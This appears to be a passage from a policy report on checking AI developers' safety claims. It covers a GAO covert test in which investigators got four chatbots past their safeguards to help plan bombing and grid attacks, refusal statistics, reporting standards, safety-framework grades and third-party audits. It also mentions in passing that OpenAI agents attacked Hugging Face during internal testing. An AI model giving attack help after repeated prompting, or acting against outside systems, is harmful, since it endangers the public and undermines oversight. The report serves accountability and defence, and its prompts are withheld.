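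Illinois also requires developers to undergo an independent audit. This matters because under SB 53 developers summarize their own results, and the state does not check the summaries before release.

| Rule | What it demands | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency's own tests and impact assessment for high-impact uses | A reviewer in the agency and the official who accepts the risk; OMB on request | Before the use begins |
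| M-25-22 | Tests of the products on offer; a description of the vendor's testing | The buying agency | Before the award, then throughout the contract |
| M-26-04 | A usage policy, a model or system card, user guidance and a way to give feedback | The buying agency, which must request them | In the solicitation |
| GSA clause | Notice of security incidents and violations; a summary of the system's recorded steps | The contracting officer for notices; the agency for the summary | Within 72 hours for notices; during use for the summary |
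| SB 53, transparency report | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside involvement (large developers) | The public | Before or at deployment |
| SB 53, reports to the state | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days for incidents; usually every three months for summaries |
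| EU code of practice | A confidential model report | The EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the European market |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published account of risk management; incident reports | The public for the account; the state for incidents | From January 2027; within 72 hours for incidents |

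## Independent checks on what developers report

Outsiders can check what a developer has reported by using the product as any customer would, or they can ask for access to the model, the test records and the staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took the first approach in 2026.

### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks in the United States. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that all four eventually helped. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to harm national security and the economy. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users and did not tell the developers.

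MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the platforms. GAO then randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. It ran one test on each platform.

In every test, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO did not reveal which platform produced which result, and it withheld the prompts and techniques to prevent copying.

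GAO then asked experts to judge the results. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive design he was shown would detonate, Cybernews reports, and other experts thought the attacks on the grid would do damage. Investigators also visited the proposed sites and found inaccurate maps and physical barriers that the chatbots had overlooked, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it was judging whether the information could help someone plan, not whether an attack would succeed. It left some instructions untested for safety reasons.

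GAO accepted Anthropic's criticism that four tests were too few for statistical significance. Even if all four had repeated a single experiment, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. The tests used different platforms and scenarios, so they also can't show which chatbot was safest. But a single success is enough to show that a determined user could get past a chatbot's safeguards.

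### How much the chatbots contributed

GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, but it is concerned that the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours, when the work might otherwise take weeks or months. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the results with those of people doing the same task without a chatbot, and so could not measure how much the chatbots had helped.

If a second team with only a search engine had needed 14 hours, the chatbots would have made little difference, but the finding would be alarming if that team had needed six weeks. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but considered any measurement of speed outside the scope of its work. The "weeks or months" figure is therefore an estimate, though the people who made it had consulted experts.

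OpenAI raised a related problem, arguing that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. A less experienced attacker might have got less out of the same answers. GAO replied that ChatGPT had still provided information someone could use in an attack.

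These objections seriously weaken the claim that AI sped up the planning, but they have much less effect on the finding about safeguards. The safeguards were supposed to keep this information from someone planning an attack, even if that person could have found it in a library.

### Refusal rates and persistent users

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* cites Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, on how one company classified more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. By the company's count, the model gave harmless answers to about a third, refused another third, and steered the conversation towards something less harmful in the rest. Walsh thought the company was almost "showing off" its safeguards.

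The company was probably OpenAI, which said it had reviewed 325 responses and found that three fell short of its policies. A 0.9% failure rate would look acceptable in a system card, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

As with Astra's refusal rate, repeated attempts explain much of the gap. If each of 300 requests had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. GAO's result is therefore consistent with the low jailbreak rates xAI reported for Grok 4.20, but it shows why a buyer shouldn't read a 98% refusal rate as a 98% chance of stopping an attacker.

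Anthropic told GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers. This design is sensible, but the later layers have to act in time. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, IBTimes UK reports. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. Removing an answer doesn't help much if the user has already copied it, although a late alert could still lead a company to call the police.

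All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*. Models released after the tests include Grok 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI reran the old prompts on Astra and reported that it refused the ones behind all three failures. No outsider has verified this. Even if OpenAI is right, rerunning old prompts is an easier test than the original, because they were written to get around an older model. GAO's investigators would have changed their approach when Astra refused. A better check would give them another 12 hours with the new model.

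FedScoop reports that GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products, not a government program. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She has promised an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing.

### What the test means for government versions

GAO tested commercial products, so its results don't measure how a government version would respond. A government version could do worse. For example, Claude Gov's safeguards could not block anything, and xAI may offer agencies its models' full functionality.

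SpaceXAI told GAO, in its reply, that it moderates different kinds of account differently, and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If a developer relaxes its moderation for paying customers, it may relax it further for officials with security clearances. That might be reasonable, since an agency knows who its users are and can keep records of what they ask. But the published refusal rate would then no longer describe the version the agency uses.

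An agency could use GAO's method by giving a few of its own staff 12 hours with the version it plans to buy and asking them to misuse it in ways that matter to the agency. Staff at a benefits office, for example, might try to extract another applicant's records. The exercise would probably show whether the safeguards described in the system card also protect the product on offer, though it would not produce a reliable failure rate.

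### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, calls for developers to report the kind of baseline that Anthropic found missing from GAO's work. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. They wanted outsiders to be able to judge how rigorous a test was, so a model card can do well on STREAM even if the model it describes is dangerous.

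The standard covers six subjects. A developer should explain which danger a test represents and what score would raise or settle the concern. It should describe how it wrote and graded the questions, and state which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how hard testers tried to get the model's best performance. It should report the results with a measure of uncertainty and a human baseline. The developer should also explain how the scores led to its conclusion about risk and what evidence would have changed that conclusion.

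Readers of SpaceXAI's August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 can compare the model's virology score of 67.4% with the human experts' average. But they can't tell whether a score of 75% would have stopped the release, because SpaceXAI has not published its safety thresholds.

SpaceXAI initially answered the question about safeguards incorrectly in the card for Grok 4.5, and the correction changed what the scores meant.

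Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, about two points less than Grok 4.6. On a test of 300 questions, chance could move either score by about five points, so it might explain the whole difference.

A developer could complete the STREAM template and still have run a weak test or described a good one inaccurately. STREAM makes weak tests easier to spot, but someone who can see the records has to check whether the description is true.

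### Grading the safety frameworks

Researchers have also graded the frameworks that set out what developers will do with their test results. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

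The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so almost half the available marks were for things that none of the twelve companies did well enough. Even if the criteria are too strict for a young industry, a buyer can still use them to ask about a particular gap without accepting the overall grade.

Some of these scores are now out of date. Since the study, xAI has issued two versions of its framework and Anthropic has changed some of its thresholds. The grades cover only the written policies of late 2025, and checking whether a company followed them would again require access to its records.

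### What an auditor needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what that access would involve. They define an audit as a third party using non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They observe that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products, as GAO's did. Developers that grant more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

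The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for frontier AI. At the second, which the proposal calls on the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so for now even a good audit requires some trust in the developer.

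METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, the results of which appear in Anthropic's September card, is a useful comparison because the terms are public.

| Need | What Brundage and colleagues propose | METR's test of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, across the whole company | Whether the model would speed up AI research, or AI already had; no assessment of alignment |
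| Access | Model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, as the audit requires | Access to the model before release, used for five tasks |
| Time | Regular deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring | Ten business days |
| Freedom to publish | The company can correct errors of fact but not influence the conclusions | METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text |
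| Money | Full disclosure of financial ties, and alternatives to payment by the audited company | Unpaid |

METR is the most financially independent from developers. An auditor who depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. Anthropic left UK AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 in September, and any evaluator who publishes something unwelcome could worry about being excluded too.

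The editing arrangement is harder to judge. METR had final say over its summary, which is an important protection, but readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they don't know whether Anthropic corrected a date or softened a conclusion.

Developers have sometimes given deeper access than METR's test required. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for monitoring, according to CyberScoop. The institute was looking for ways to misuse GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in biology. With this material, a tester can learn which safeguard failed and why, whereas GAO could see only that an answer had got past the safeguards.

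Some contributors to the auditing proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business if governments adopted it. That is a reason to scrutinize how much auditing the proposal recommends, but it doesn't make its account of the access problem wrong.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements in health and defense. Each audit would list the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse automatically when an assumption no longer held. This would have helped the buyers of Corvid, the hypothetical model installed on a government server without its summary checker. An audit of the public version would have listed the checker's presence as an assumption, so the vendor could not have relied on that audit to sell the version without it.

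### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that month, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

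An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas Illinois requires audits by law.

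Outsiders tested Anthropic's next major release, the 5.2 models, before it came out in November. This is little evidence of progress, because outsiders had also tested Opus 5.5, before either promise could have had much effect. Testing a finished model is also a smaller job than monitoring a company while it builds one. To show that they have kept their promises, the companies would need to name the evaluators and auditors, say who pays them and what they can see, and confirm that these reviewers may publish unfavourable findings. A government buyer can ask for those details now.

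### Secrecy, security and delay

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Their training methods are trade secrets, and a thief who copied a model with strong hacking ability could use it without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize records that are too sensitive to share directly. Boards and some regulators could receive the full report, while the public could receive a redacted version. They note that companies already open their files to financial auditors, potential buyers and people hired to test their network security.

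The comparison is convincing for trade secrets but less so for a dangerous model, because a company can sue over a leaked document but can't recall a stolen model. The risk of theft is a reason to have auditors test such models on the developer's own computers, not a reason to deny them access.

Secrecy can also protect a checker from scrutiny. Anthropic told GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO was right not to publish the prompts, but it could privately give each developer the transcripts from its own models. GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one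 company, which suggests that it has already shared some of this material.

Audits could also delay releases. A full audit of a company could take months, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks after Opus 5.5. The auditing proposal addresses this by dividing the work. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a narrower review, and software would monitor for changes between reviews. The review before a launch could then focus on what was new.

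This could work for a modest update, but a model with a new and dangerous ability might still need a long review. The field also has too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues want to train and accredit more of them quickly, but warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise if quality slips. They propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.
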